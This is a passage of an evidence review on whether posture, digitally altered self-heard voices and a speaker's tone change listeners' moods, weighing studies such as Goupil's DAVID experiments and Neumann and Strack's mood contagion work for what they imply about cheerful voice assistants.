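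The 0.06 figure is less certain than it looks because few studies include a neutral posture. In *Commentary on Elkjær et al.'s (2020) Meta-Analysis*, Körner and two colleagues also criticise the review's open-science practices and identify studies it missed. Individual experiments have had mixed results. In two experiments with 110 and 79 people, *Bodily feedback: expansive and upward posture facilitates the experience of positive affect* (2022) found that holding expansive, upward poses while listening to emotionally ambiguous music led to more positive feelings. But when Kristopher Smith and Coren Apicella assigned 247 men to high-power, neutral or low-power poses after a physical contest, they found no overall effect on hormones, risk-taking or even how powerful the men felt, according to Pacific Standard's *Power Poses May Not Work After All*.

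A neutral comparison matters as much for voice assistants as it does for posture. Suppose users feel better after the bright version of the appointment sentence than after the dull one. If voices work as postures seem to, the dull version lowered their mood and the bright one did little, so a company that brightened an ordinary voice would barely improve how users feel.

### Posture outside the laboratory

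*The Power of Posing* (Mikkelsen, Elkjær and colleagues, 2025), the most demanding recent test, asked 127 adults in Denmark to choose one difficult thing to do in their daily lives each week for 12 weeks, such as going on a first date or finishing a piece of work. Shortly before doing it, they played a three-minute recording that told them to adopt an expansive, contractive or neutral posture, or to walk on the spot. Each person received every instruction three times, in random order.

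The instructions made no detectable difference. People carried out their plans to about the same extent in all four conditions, averaging 3.9 or 4.0 out of 5, and the overall effects on their feelings ranged from *d* = 0.02 to 0.06. Negative feelings fell between planning the task and just before doing it, whichever recording people heard. Researchers who had tested only the expansive posture, before and after, might have attributed the improvement to the pose.

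The trial has weaknesses. It could reliably detect only effects of about 0.3 or more, and the analysis excluded 143 of the 270 people recruited because they completed fewer than three weeks. Participants played the recordings in only about two thirds of the completed weeks, and nobody could check whether they adopted the posture. Mikkelsen and colleagues also suggest that brief, exaggerated poses may have less effect in daily life than in a laboratory. Still, an assistant's tone would also have to work under everyday conditions like these.

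Nobody knows how long the effects last after people leave the pose, even in the laboratory. Most experimenters asked about feelings during the pose or soon after it, so the results that have held up are about momentary feelings, not moods.

### What participants know about a pose

In almost all of this research, participants are aware of their posture because an experimenter has told them to put their feet on a desk or hunch their shoulders, and to hold the position for a minute or more. At most, a cover story hides the reason for the posture.

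In the meta-analysis by Körner and colleagues, posture effects were noticeably larger in studies without a cover story and in studies where the same people tried several poses and could compare them. They conclude that demand characteristics might explain part of the overall effect. Similarly, in the Many Smiles Collaboration, smiling had a larger effect on people who were more aware of the hypothesis.

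Hiding a study's purpose does not hide the posture from participants. Takayama and Sekiya (2026), in *Investigating postures and movements associated with psychological arousal and valence*, told 20 students in Japan that they were measuring physiological responses, and none of the students realised the real purpose before the debriefing. Skipping left them in a lively, pleasant state, while lying down and a meditation posture left them in a calm, pleasant one. The sample is small, and skipping is exercise as well as a posture. Even if larger studies confirm the result, it would not show that posture can change feelings without being noticed, because the students knew they were skipping.

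Posture research therefore offers some evidence that a cheerful tone can influence users who hear it but don't suspect its effect, although the doubts about demand effects mentioned earlier still apply. It offers hardly any evidence that changes in the voice too slight to hear can influence them.

### Choosing what to measure

Across these studies, posture changed what people said about their feelings more reliably than what they did, and it barely affected their physiology. *Can Tai Chi and Qigong Postures Shape Our Mood?* describes one exception, a 1982 experiment in which people who had stooped for three minutes gave up sooner on an unsolvable puzzle than people who had sat upright, yet reported no difference in their feelings. The meta-analyses suggest that such results are unusual.

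One explanation is that posture produces a real but weak feeling, which fades before it can alter a decision or a hormone level. Another is that ratings reflect things besides feeling, such as politeness or the participant's opinion of the pose. Both probably contribute, and self-reports alone cannot separate them. If a study of synthetic voices only asks users how they feel right after listening, it relies on the measure that is most likely to show an effect and most easily influenced by things other than feeling.

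Behaviour is a useful check on how people say they feel, but one yes-or-no choice per person, like the $2 gamble, is too crude to detect a small effect. An experimenter testing a voice assistant could instead record many small decisions, such as whether each user accepts a new appointment or asks for another day, and specify in advance which of them count. If users reported feeling better but their decisions did not change, the voice might still have improved their mood slightly, but the evidence would be no stronger than it is now for power poses.

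## Does hearing one's own voice altered change how one feels?

Vocal feedback is the effect that the sound of a person's own voice has on what they feel. Experimenters can seldom hide a smile or a pose from the person holding it, but they can more easily hide a change to the sound of that person's voice. With a microphone, a computer and headphones, they can alter the voice as the person talks, so that the speaker hears a slightly happier or sadder version of it.

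### How the software alters a voice

The main experiments use DAVID, the program that Rachman and colleagues tested on listeners in four languages. It builds each emotion from a few simple effects:

- Pitch shift raises or lowers the whole voice. The program holds a few milliseconds of sound in memory and plays them back slightly faster or slower than they came in.
- Inflection bends the pitch at the start of an utterance, which the program recognises by a jump in loudness. In the happy setting the pitch starts 200 cents too low, overshoots by 140 cents and settles within half a second.
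- Vibrato adds the tremor of a frightened voice. It moves the pitch up and down by 40 cents about 8.5 times a second, at a slightly irregular rate.
- Filtering brightens the happy voice and darkens the sad one.

The pitch shift delays the sound by 10 milliseconds and the audio equipment adds another 9.5, for a total of 19.5. People can speak normally with a delay of about 20 milliseconds. Participants wear closed headphones so that they don't hear their real voice just before the altered one.

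Rachman's team also tested whether the altered speech sounds natural. They mixed altered recordings with real emotional speech, told listeners that a computer had changed some of the clips, and asked them to rate how natural each clip sounded from 1 to 100. French listeners gave real speech an average of 64.9, the sad setting 52.2, the happy setting 46.9 and the frightened setting 22.0. If altered and real speech sounded equally natural, a random altered clip would be rated above a random real one half the time. Among French listeners, this happened 22% of the time for happy clips and 3% for frightened ones. Among Japanese listeners, it happened 16% of the time for happy clips.

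The sad voice sounds fairly natural, the happy voice less so, and the frightened voice clearly artificial to anyone listening for it. But these listeners were trying to spot the computer-altered voices. Someone reading aloud while hearing their own voice through headphones has other things to focus on, and most people expect to sound a little strange in a recording.

### Reading aloud in somebody else's mood

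In *Covert digital manipulation of vocal emotion alter speakers' emotional states* (2016), Aucouturier, Johansson and colleagues had people read a short, emotionally neutral text aloud while the program DAVID altered their voices for about 12 minutes. Each person heard only one change, towards happiness, sadness or fear, which the program introduced very gradually.

The researchers wanted to know whether people monitor their tone of voice the way they monitor their words. A speaker who says the wrong word often stops and corrects it. If speakers also check their tone against the one they intended, they should notice when the two differ. Participants might have objected that the altered voice was "not how I'm supposed to sound", Aucouturier told Science Friday's *The Emotive Power of Voice*.

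Few participants noticed that their voices were being altered as they read aloud for several minutes, though later papers disagree on how few. Goupil and colleagues put the detection rate at 14%. Costa, Jung and colleagues (2018), in *Regulating Feelings During Interpersonal Conflicts by Changing Voice Self-perception*, write that only 3 of 109 participants detected a change. Presumably the higher figure also counts people who heard something odd but did not suspect tampering.

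People who heard themselves sounding happier reported more positive feelings, and those who heard themselves sounding sadder reported more negative ones. Their skin conductance, which rises when people sweat slightly, also changed. Aucouturier and colleagues called this the first evidence that feedback through hearing can alter emotional experience. Most participants didn't know their voices had been altered, so they could hardly have been giving the answers the experimenters wanted. This is a serious advantage over the work on posture.

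Skin conductance tracks how activated people are, not whether they feel good or bad, so it can't confirm that the happy voice made anyone happier. The result for the frightened voice is the least secure of the three because that voice sounds so artificial. Science Friday describes matching moods for the happy and sad voices, and the team used those two in its later experiment. The groups were also small. Even without a control group, splitting the 109 people among the three altered voices would have put only about 36 in each. Comparing two groups of that size can reliably detect differences of about *d* = 0.67 or more, which is roughly twice the effect of a deliberate smile. Studies that small also tend to overestimate the effects they find.

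### Thirty-six imagined situations

Too few people noticed the altered voice in the 2016 experiment to show whether noticing matters. Goupil and colleagues, who included three members of the earlier team, tried to get more people to notice. They switched each person between happy, sad and unaltered voices every four trials, and each change reached full strength in 2.5 seconds. The earlier experiment had gradually introduced a single altered voice to each person.

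They tested 55 people and excluded seven because of technical faults. The remaining 48 read 36 short scenarios aloud in French, such as receiving good or bad news, and after each one talked about how they would feel. Reading and talking took 79 seconds per scenario on average. They then rated, from 0 to 100, how negative or positive they would feel, how aroused they would be, and how confident they were in those judgements. Each person did 12 scenarios with a happy voice, 12 with a sad voice and 12 with their own voice unaltered. The pitch shifts were DAVID's usual ones, but the happy voice had a boost in the frequencies that smiling strengthens. Participants were told that the study was about how feelings arise in imaginary situations, which was true but incomplete.

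Of the 31 people who did not detect the manipulation, 23 found nothing wrong with their voice. The other eight thought it sounded strange but blamed the headphones.

Across all 48 people, the altered voices had no significant effect on how positive the ratings were. Among the 31 who had not detected the change, the happy voice raised ratings by 0.16 standard deviations compared with the unaltered voice (95% interval 0.04 to 0.27). The sad voice had no measurable effect (*d* = 0.07), although the researchers had expected it to lower ratings, as it had in 2016. The difference between the happy and sad voices was just short of significance. Among the 17 who had detected the change, neither voice had a significant effect.

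Goupil and colleagues report an effect of *d* = 0.51 for the happy voice, which isn't comparable to the 0.3 for a deliberate smile. The 0.51 is the average shift divided by the standard deviation of that shift across people, which was only about 0.3, so it mainly reflects how consistent the shift was. The average shift was 0.16 standard deviations of a person's ratings. If someone's ratings had a standard deviation of 25 points, the happy voice would have moved them by 4 points out of 100.

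The sad voice may have had an effect that doesn't show in the average. In pleasant scenarios it increased the share of ratings in the more negative half of a person's range from 32% to 43%. In unpleasant scenarios the happy voice reduced that share from 72% to 64%. Where the voice suited the situation, it changed little. The researchers suggest that a tone that fits the situation gives people no new information, whereas hearing themselves sound cheerful about bad news does. This would matter for an assistant that has to announce a cancelled appointment. But they explored the idea after the predicted effect of the sad voice had failed to appear, and they say the experiment was not designed to test it.

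The other two ratings are harder to interpret. Among people who hadn't detected the change, the sad voice made them 0.27 standard deviations less sure of how they would feel. Both altered voices slightly raised the arousal people expected to feel. Because the happy and sad voices had the same effect on arousal, it looks more like a reaction to an unusual sound than an emotion. Goupil and colleagues doubt this, because the increase was no larger among people who had noticed something.

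### A correction that speakers don't know they make

People can report only the changes they can put into words, so Goupil and colleagues also looked for a sign of detection in the voice itself. When people speak, the brain predicts how their words will sound and compares the prediction with what they hear. If software raises the pitch of their voice in the headphones, many speakers compensate by lowering their real pitch, often without knowing that anything has changed. No participant in the 2016 study showed this vocal compensation, probably because the change was so gradual and never reversed.

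DAVID takes the speaker's real voice as input, so the researchers could measure its pitch separately from what the speaker heard. For each participant, they tested whether the real pitch differed from that person's usual range, first in the happy trials and then in the sad ones. Half the participants showed no such shift. Most of the others shifted their pitch in the opposite direction to the software's change, as expected, but four raised their pitch when the software had also raised it. The researchers counted those four as compensating too.

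Fifteen of the 31 people who had reported nothing had adjusted their pitch in at least one condition. In the conditions where people had not adjusted, the happy voice raised ratings by 0.25 standard deviations. Where they had, it made no significant difference, and the average effect was slightly negative. The voice in the headphones was still clearly higher than normal after the adjustment, so the adjustment had not cancelled the manipulation. Goupil and colleagues conclude that part of the brain had registered that the sound was not the speaker's own and had discounted the emotion in it.

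That conclusion is based on very few people. Only eight of the 31 had adjusted their pitch in response to the happy voice, two of them in the wrong direction. The test for compensation was also lenient. With two tests per person at a 10% threshold, about nine of the 48 people would appear to compensate by chance, compared with the 24 who did. The researchers report similar results with a stricter threshold, but the difference between people who had compensated and those who hadn't was barely significant (*p* = 0.047).

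Compensation can also be read in the opposite way. Speakers who lower their pitch because their voice sounds too high in the headphones are treating the sound as information about their own speech. They would have had nothing to correct if their brains had attributed the voice to someone else.

### Does the voice have to seem one's own?

Whether an assistant's voice could affect users' emotions in this way depends on the claim that speakers must take the altered voice for their own. That claim therefore deserves close scrutiny, but the sample behind it may be too limited to allow much.

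The finding is more credible because participants trying to please the researchers would have produced the opposite pattern. In the Many Smiles Collaboration, greater awareness of the hypothesis went with a larger effect, but here the participants most likely to guess the hypothesis showed no effect. Bem's theory predicts this, because people who realise that a computer has brightened their voice have no reason to infer anything from it. James's account has more difficulty explaining it, unless hearing a voice through headphones doesn't count as a bodily sensation.

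The comparison between people who noticed and people who didn't is less solid. Nobody assigned participants to notice, so the 17 who did may have differed in other ways, such as having better ears or being less absorbed in the scenarios. With so few people, the experiment also had about an even chance of missing an effect as consistent as the one in the other group. The two groups did differ significantly from each other in how positive they expected to feel, which supports the comparison for that rating, but they didn't on the other two. For confidence, the effect was significant among people who hadn't noticed and not among people who had, but the difference between the groups was far from significant (*p* = 0.58). The abstract's statement that the effect disappeared with detection is therefore fair for the first rating but too strong for the other two.

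On the rating that supports the claim, the reported gap between the groups in the happy condition was 0.27 standard deviations, larger than the 0.16 by which the happy voice raised ratings among people who hadn't noticed the change. The ratings of those who had noticed must therefore have fallen slightly. This may have been chance, or some of them may have suspected that the voice was meant to influence them and shifted their ratings the other way, which would be resistance rather than a lack of effect.

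The experiment also measured only whether participants noticed a change, not whether they felt the voice was someone else's. The eight people who blamed the headphones had an outside explanation for what they heard, yet they are counted among those who took the voice as their own. A better test would also have had participants listen to a stranger talking through the same scenarios, with and without the happy alteration. If altering the stranger's voice had left their ratings unchanged, self-attribution would be the obvious explanation for the original effect. If it had raised their ratings just as much, the effect would not depend on the voice being one's own. An intermediate test could use the real-time conversion proposed in *Digital Speech Makeup*, which lets people hear their own speech in someone else's voice. This would keep the words and timing but change the apparent speaker.

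Another difficulty is that participants rated how they would feel if they received some piece of news, not how they felt at the time. Someone who talks the matter through and hears themselves sounding fairly cheerful may conclude that they would cope, without feeling any better. The 2016 experiment did ask about people's actual mood, but too few participants noticed the alteration for it to examine attribution. So one experiment shows a change in mood and the other shows that detection matters, but we have to assume that the second finding also applies to actual mood.

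Goupil and colleagues call their study a partial replication of the 2016 study because the happy voice had an effect again but the sad voice did not. The replication was not independent, because the two teams share members and used the same software. Other results also supported the pen experiment before 17 other laboratories repeated it.

### Quarrels and debates

Costa and colleagues, a different group based mainly at Cornell University and Microsoft Research, tested altered voices during couples' real disagreements. They recruited 27 couples aged 18 to 24 and analysed data from 24 of them. The partners sat in separate rooms and talked over an audio call, first about their day for ten minutes and then about something they disagreed on for another ten. One partner in each couple heard their own voice through headphones, either unaltered or made to sound calmer by lowering its pitch by 30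 cents and giving it a darker sound. The other partner always heard the speaker's unaltered voice.

Nobody in the calmer condition realised that software was involved. Some heard a difference but explained it in other ways. One thought their voice was getting lower "maybe because I'm getting sick". A test that measured only whether people noticed a change would misclassify this participant, who noticed it but still took the voice to be their own.

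Anxiety increased during the quarrel in every group except the people who heard themselves sounding calmer, whose ratings fell by 0.41 points on a five-point scale. Costa and colleagues conclude that the calmer voice regulated their anxiety, but the statistics don't quite support that. If hearing the calmer voice helped, it should have affected the partner who heard it more than the partner who didn't, and the test for this was not significant. The researchers did find that both members of the calmer-voice couples, taken together, became less anxious than other couples, and that people who heard their own voice, altered or not, differed from those who didn't.

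The partners may have calmed down because they were arguing with a calmer person, but it is just as possible that the couples who got the calmer voice happened to have milder quarrels. The researchers also tested ten emotions for effects of three factors and found two significant results in those 30 tests, when one or two would be expected by chance. One of six measures of heart activity differed between the couples, again without a clear difference between the partner who heard the altered voice and the one who didn't. The couples with the calmer voice did not rate the conversation as significantly more positive.

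In a second experiment, 22 politically liberal people debated gay marriage, racial profiling and Syrian refugees with an opponent who was really a recording. The recording included insults such as "You are stupid". In one debate, participants heard their own voice with its pitch lowered by 5.5%, or about 98 cents. All of them noticed, and called the voice "deeper", "lower" or "darker". Five found it distracting because it seemed like another person's voice, although they said the distraction wore off.

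They nevertheless felt more powerful. Their average score was 10.32 with the lowered voice and 7.68 with the ordinary one, on a scale from −11 to 19 (an effect size, *d*, of about 0.44). Their positive and negative emotions did not change significantly. Costa and colleagues write that they excluded four participants who had realised that the opponent was a recording, but their tables list 22 people in each condition, so it is unclear which participants the figures cover.

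This result does not necessarily contradict Goupil and colleagues, even though everyone noticed the change and it still had an effect. People can notice that they sound deeper and still accept the voice as their own, as they do when they have a cold. But the result also resembles the research on power poses, where people reported feeling more powerful and little else changed. Participants knew that the study was about audio feedback and could hear that their voice had dropped when the researchers asked how strong and dominant they felt, so some of them may have been rating the voice rather than their own feelings.

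### Where an assistant could use this route

If vocal feedback works only when people take the voice they hear to be their own, an assistant that brightens its own voice does not trigger it directly. It could still trigger it indirectly if users adapt their speech to its tone and so hear their own voices become brighter.

A product could also alter the user's voice instead of the assistant's. Many telephones and headsets play some of the speaker's voice back through the earpiece so that people don't shout, and software could change the emotional tone of that sound, as DAVID does. Lund University's *way you sound affects your mood*, a press release about the 2016 experiment, suggests using the technique in karaoke, and perhaps to change the emotional atmosphere of online meetings and games. Altering users' own voices would apply these findings much more directly than making an assistant sound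 cheerful, and users would have little chance of hearing the change.

An assistant that answers in a clone of the user's voice is a harder case, because the user would recognise the voice but know that they hadn't spoken. Goupil and colleagues favour the account that the brain identifies its own speech by matching the sound to a prediction. The brain would have no such prediction for a clone's speech, so on this account the clone should count as someone else's voice, however familiar it sounds, though none of these experiments tested this.

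These studies give some guidance on which changes people fail to hear. In the 2016 experiment, where the change was gradual and never reversed, at most 14% noticed it. When Goupil and colleagues made the changes abrupt and frequent, 35% noticed, and everyone noticed a drop of nearly a semitone in the debates. People have heard their own voices all their lives and know how they meant to sound. They lack that advantage with an assistant's voice, so a designer who shifted its tone gradually over several weeks could probably keep most users from noticing. It is more doubtful that the shift would affect them.

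In one of the three debates, Costa and colleagues tested this by leaving the participant's own voice alone and raising the pitch of the opponent's by 5.5%, or about 93 cents. Positive emotions averaged 29.6, compared with 29.4 when nobody's voice was altered, and negative emotions averaged 14.1, compared with 13.9. With 22 people, the experiment could have missed a modest effect, and an insult delivered at a higher pitch is very different from a friendly voice.

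## Does another speaker's tone change the listener's mood?

The closest human precedent for a cheerful assistant is a set of experiments in which people listened to a reader rather than a hostile opponent. Roland Neumann and Fritz Strack, who also worked on the pen experiment, published them in 2000 as *Mood Contagion*.

### A philosophical text in two voices

Neumann and Strack told participants to expect a comprehension test, then played them a philosophical text with no particular emotional content, read in either a slightly happy or a slightly sad voice. The test gave participants good reason to focus on the argument rather than the reader's feelings. Afterwards, those who heard the happy voice reported a better mood than those who heard the sad one.

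This closely resembles the appointment sentence, because the words stayed the same, the emotion was slight, and the listeners were concentrating on the content. Neumann and Strack also asked the listeners how they themselves felt, which many studies of emotional voices don't do.

Neumann and Strack argued that empathy did not explain their results well. In that explanation, a listener works out that the reader is sad, imagines being in the same position and comes to share the feeling. But listeners who deliberately tried to share the reader's feelings had a different experience from those who merely listened. Neumann and Strack's interpretation was that people who try to empathise know where their feeling comes from, so they have an emotion about something, while people who merely listen are left with a mood that has no obvious cause.

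In another of the experiments, participants repeated the text aloud and took on the reader's tone without being asked to. Neumann and Strack explained this by the "perception–behaviour link", an idea from the psychologists Tanya Chartrand and John Bargh that seeing or hearing someone do something makes people more likely to do it themselves. Copying the tone could then produce the matching mood. But people might copy a voice and catch its mood without the copying causing the mood. To establish that copying is the cause, an experimenter would have to prevent it and see whether the mood effect disappeared.

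The comprehension test hid the purpose of the experiment, but listeners who paid attention could presumably still hear that the reader sounded slightly sad. The result is therefore weak evidence about changes too slight to hear. People who sound sad also change their speed, pitch, pauses and emphasis all at once, so we can't tell from the experiments which of these mattered.

The samples were small by current standards, and psychologists did not yet routinely preregister their studies. A hypothetical experiment with 30 people hearing each version could reliably detect only differences of about *d* = 0.74 or more. No independent laboratory appears to have published a preregistered direct replication of the mood result, which is a serious gap.

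The closest evidence is a failed replication of a related finding. *Mimicry of ingroup and outgroup emotional expressions* repeated an earlier experiment on whether people copy the emotions they see in faces and hear in vocal sounds. Participants smiled at happy faces, but the researchers found no copying of anger, fear or sadness in faces, or of any emotion in voices. They suspect the replication failed because of their design, in which each participant saw or heard every condition. The experiment measured expressions rather than moods, so it weakens one explanation of Neumann and Strack's result but doesn't test the result itself.

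### Smiles that can be heard

Smiling stretches the lips and shortens the vocal tract, which raises the tract's resonant frequencies, called formants, and makes the voice sound brighter. Arias, Belin and Aucouturier (2018), in *Auditory smiles trigger unconscious facial imitation*, built software that adds this effect to recorded speech. It raises the first two formants and strengthens the third without changing the words, pitch or speed. It can also reverse the effect to produce an "unsmiling" voice.

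Thirty-five people rated how much the speaker was smiling in 60 sentences, some of them altered, while electrodes recorded the muscle that lifts the corners of the mouth and the one that draws the brows into a frown. The smiling muscle was more active after smiling sentences than after unsmiling ones (*d* = 0.52), and the frowning muscle was less active (*d* = −0.41). The difference in the smiling muscle appeared between 1.1 and 1.9 seconds after people began listening.

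Listeners' frowning muscle relaxed whenever they thought the speaker was smiling, whether or not they were right. Their smiling muscle responded to the sound itself, and was more active for smiles they had missed than for unsmiling sentences they had judged correctly.

Listeners may have heard some of the smiles counted as "missed". Arias and colleagues counted a smile as recognised if its rating was above the median of 4.9, which happened 63% of the time. Someone who rated a sentence 4.5 may therefore have heard a faint smile that was counted as missed. The researchers reached the same conclusion when they analysed the full range of ratings, which eases the concern about the cutoff. But they never asked listeners whether they had heard a smile at all, and the task had told them to listen for one.

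In *Facial mimicry in the congenitally blind*, Arias, Bellmann and Aucouturier (2021) found that people blind from birth also imitate smiles heard in speech. They can't have learned this by watching faces, but they may have learned it by hearing their own voices change when they smile.

A team in Tours has since repeated the experiment. In *Emotional contagion to vocal smile revealed by combined pupil reactivity and motor resonance*, Merchie, Ranty and colleagues (2024) tested 25 people and again found that the smiling muscle was more active after smiling sentences than after unsmiling ones, whether or not listeners had judged them correctly. But this doesn't show that listeners smiled back, because on average the muscle was less active after both kinds of sentence than it had been beforehand. It just relaxed less after the smiling ones.

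*Vocal smile is recognized but not embodied in autistic adults* (2025), by the same team, compared 21 non-autistic adults with 20 autistic adults. Both groups recognised the smiles equally well, but only the non-autistic group showed the muscle response (*p* = 0.03). The difference between the groups was not significant, so the title overstates the finding. Still, the result suggests that users could hear the cheerfulness in an assistant's voice without their faces responding. Jean-Julien Aucouturier co-authored all four of these papers, so a fully independent replication would be stronger evidence than another from the same network.

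It is also unclear whether people respond this way when they aren't judging voices. Arias and colleagues left the question open. Merchie's team asked participants to rate the sentences because, they wrote, passive listening produces no such response, but the study they cite for this was of autistic children. In *Facing Emotional Vocalizations and Instrumental Sounds* (Wołoszyn, Hohol and colleagues, 2025), sighted and blind people listened freely to emotional sounds, and both groups' faces responded to human sounds such as laughter and screams, though a laugh is a much stronger stimulus than a hint of a smile in a sentence about an appointment.

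### From a heard smile to a feeling

Even if users copy the smile they hear in an assistant's voice, smiling may do little for their mood. The effect of smiling on mood, called facial feedback, was modest when people smiled deliberately and slight or absent when they were led to smile without realizing it.

Mui, Goudbeek and colleagues (2018) measured both mimicry and mood in *Smile Mimicry and Emotional Contagion in Audio-Visual Computer-Mediated Communication*. Participants had what they believed was a live video call with someone working for the researchers, who either smiled radiantly throughout or kept a neutral expression. People who saw the smile smiled more themselves but didn't report feeling more jovial. They could see a broad smile as well as hear the person, so a voice alone would probably have less effect.

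Arias and colleagues also mention that the emotion may come first and cause the smile. Merchie and colleagues favour a similar explanation. Their participants' pupils widened more after altered sentences than after neutral ones (0.21 against 0.14 mm), and more after unsmiling sentences than smiling ones. These differences appeared within about two seconds, compared with about three for the smiling muscle's response. The researchers conclude that the emotional state begins early and does not depend on the facial response.

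However, pupils also widen with attention and mental effort, and a sentence altered by software may just sound odd. Nobody asked the participants how they felt. The timing is not strong evidence either, because the smiling muscle responded within two seconds in the 2018 experiment, about as fast as the pupils did here. If Merchie and colleagues are right, a heard smile could affect mood without any feedback from the face, so it would matter less that facial feedback is weak.

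### From the assistant's voice to the user's own

People in conversation tend to become more alike in pitch, loudness and speed, which phoneticians call alignment or convergence. If users' voices shifted towards a bright-sounding assistant's in this way, self-attribution would not be an obstacle, because the brighter voice they heard would be their own.

There is reasonable evidence that people align their speech with that of machines. In *Toward Adaptive Conversational Interfaces* (2004), Sharon Oviatt, Courtney Darves and Rachel Coulston had children aged 7 to 10 ask questions of animated characters with synthetic voices. The children adjusted their loudness and timing towards the character's. In *Imitating Siri* (2019), Michelle Cohn, Bruno Ferenc Segedin and Georgia Zellou found that adults who repeated words after Siri and after human speakers shifted their speech towards both, but less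 towards Siri.

Researchers have paid less attention to emotional tone. In *Expressiveness Influences Human Vocal Alignment Toward Voice-AI* (2019), Cohn and Zellou asked people to repeat words spoken by Amazon's Alexa, either in its regular voice or in an expressive one with exaggerated pitch movements and longer words. Other listeners judged how closely the repetitions resembled Alexa's versions. People aligned more with the expressive voice. The speech route depends on this kind of alignment, but repeating a word straight after hearing it encourages imitation, as repeating the text did for Neumann and Strack. A user who answers "Thursday's fine" is composing a reply and has less reason to copy the assistant's tone.

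It is also unclear whether alignment between speakers has much to do with shared feeling. Gaume, Hallgren and colleagues (2019) failed to replicate an earlier link between empathy and how closely the emotional arousal in clinicians' and patients' voices moved together (*Modeling empathy as synchrony in clinician and patient vocally encoded emotional arousal*).

### How much could get through

The measured muscle response, a *d* of 0.52, can replace the correlation of 0.3 assumed earlier for the first step of the smile route. For two groups of equal size, the correlation is *d* divided by the square root of (*d*² + 4), which here is about 0.25. Multiplying this by the correlation of 0.15 for a deliberate smile gives just under 0.04, or a *d* of about 0.08. Using the upper estimate for the pen instead, a *d* of 0.1, gives a final *d* of about 0.03.

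This treats the response to a heard smile as comparable to a posed smile, which probably overstates the response. Electrodes can detect muscle activity too faint to see, while participants in the Many Smiles Collaboration lifted their cheeks and held them there. It may be more realistic to assume that a heard smile produces a tenth of the movement and that feelings change in proportion, but both assumptions are guesses.

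The only usable figure for the speech route comes from Goupil and colleagues' experiment. Among people who hadn't detected the change, hearing their own voice altered to sound happier raised ratings by 0.16 standard deviations. It is unknown how far users would follow an assistant that brightened its voice as much as the software did there, so the table below gives two possibilities. It also converts each result into points on a 100-point mood scale, assuming a standard deviation of 20.

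| Route | What reaches the user's face or voice | Effect on feeling | Predicted change in mood |
|---|---|---|---|
| Copied smile, as effective as a deliberate one | Correlation of 0.25, from the measured muscle response | Correlation of 0.15, measured for posed smiles | 0.08 SD, or 1.5 points |
| Copied smile, as effective as the pen | Correlation of 0.25, from the measured muscle response | Correlation of 0.05, upper estimate | 0.03 SD, or 0.5 points |
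| Copied smile, much fainter than a posed one | One tenth of a posed smile (assumed) | 0.3 SD for a full smile, scaled down in proportion (assumed) | 0.03 SD, or 0.6 points |
| Aligned speech, following closely | Half of the assistant's change (assumed) | 0.16 SD for the full change, scaled down in proportion (assumed) | 0.08 SD, or 1.6 points |
| Aligned speech, following loosely | One fifth of the assistant's change (assumed) | 0.16 SD for the full change, scaled down in proportion (assumed) | 0.03 SD, or 0.6 points |

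An experimenter would need about 2,500 people in each group to reliably detect a difference of 0.08 standard deviations, and about 17,000 in each to detect a difference of 0.03. A company with millions of users could easily run such a test, but university laboratories rarely can.

The two routes might operate together, and a user may talk to an assistant many times a day, but it is unknown whether such small changes would add up. In the one result on duration described earlier, the effect of smiling was gone after five minutes, which suggests that the changes would mostly fade between conversations.

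These estimates are also hard to reconcile with Neumann and Strack's results. If a reader's tone affected listeners' moods only through the listeners' own faces and voices, experiments the size of theirs should rarely have detected the effect. Either the original effect was partly due to chance, or tone also affects mood in some other way.

### Altered smiles on real dates

The best evidence for another way comes from an experiment on faces. In *Aligning the smiles of dating dyads causally increases attraction* (Arias-Sarah, Bedoya and colleagues, 2024), 31 single people went on four-minute speed dates by video call. Software slightly increased or decreased each person's smile as their partner saw it, changing the two smiles in the same direction on some dates and in opposite directions on others. Nobody saw their own altered face.

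People whose partner appeared to smile more thought the partner was keener to see them again. They themselves most wanted to see the partner again when the software had increased both people's smiles, and clearly more than when it had increased one person's smile and reduced the other's (*d* above 0.55).

The researchers checked for awareness more thoroughly than most. They asked participants about the picture quality, then whether the call had given a fair impression of each person. They then revealed that software had altered some of the faces and asked participants whether their own conversations had been affected. They concluded from the answers and from transcripts of the dates that nobody had consciously noticed. Participants' ratings of how much their partner had smiled also did not differ significantly between conditions.

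Arias-Sarah and colleagues found that the artificial smiles changed how participants judged each other, but found no evidence that participants copied the smiles, which the smile route requires. The men's first formant was about 46 Hz higher when the woman they were talking to appeared to smile more. The women's voices showed no such change, and neither sex changed pitch. The study had 31 participants and many measures, so the difference between men and women needs to be replicated before anyone relies on it.

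The experiment is relevant to voice assistants because it shows that software can covertly alter an emotional signal in a live conversation and change what people think of each other. It does not show that participants' moods changed, because the researchers asked them about attraction and the conversation, not about how they felt. The experiment also included no dates with unaltered faces, so, as with posture, some of the difference may come from the reduced smiles putting people off.

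### Tone as information

A competing explanation is that listeners draw conclusions about the speaker or the news from tone, and these conclusions affect how they feel. The dating results fit this explanation well, since a smile on a date suggests interest, and participants did think their partners were more interested.

Neumann and Strack thought explanations of this kind were unlikely because their listeners were concentrating on a difficult text. But Merchie and colleagues describe a theory in which people evaluate what an event means for them quickly and unconsciously. If that theory is right, a listener could interpret a sad voice without noticing, even while trying to follow an argument.

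Some evidence fits both accounts. Wołoszyn and colleagues found that people's faces responded clearly to human vocal sounds but not to instrumental ones, although listeners rated the two kinds as similarly pleasant and arousing. This could be because an instrument has no mouth to imitate, or because its sound doesn't show how anyone feels. As they point out, sad music doesn't imply that the musician is sad. Under either account, sounding positive is evidently not enough to produce a response in the listener's face. Instruments can sound more positive in the same way that voices can. In *Even violins can cry* (2021), Bedoya, Arias and colleagues applied the artificial smile to speech and to a violin, and listeners thought that both sounded more positive.

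Other findings are easier to explain if listeners interpret what they hear. When Arias and colleagues asked people to rate a range of emotions and attitudes, the artificial smile made speakers sound more joyful but also more ironic. Listeners can't tell which is meant from the sound alone, so they have to rely on the words and the situation. An assistant that announces with an audible smile that a clinic has cancelled an appointment may sound sarcastic.

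A voice also takes on emotional meaning from the words it has spoken before, as Bliss-Moreau, Owren and Barrett (2010) found in *I like the sound of your voice*. An assistant that mostly reminds people about unpaid bills might come to sound unpleasant, however cheerful its tone. A voice's tone can also affect how people later judge the words it spoke. In *Mark My Words*, people heard a list of words in a sad, happy or neutral voice and later rated the same words in writing. Compared with words they had heard in a neutral voice, they rated words heard in a sad voice as more negative and words heard in a happy voice as more positive. The written words had no tone, so the earlier voice had changed what people associated with the words, whether or not it had changed their mood.

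The listener's relation to the speaker may even determine the direction of the effect. In the dissertation *What you get is what you see?*, Epstude (2005) argues that comparing oneself with another person influences the feelings one takes from them. Someone having a bad day who hears a cheerful voice may feel the contrast with their own mood more than the speaker's cheerfulness.

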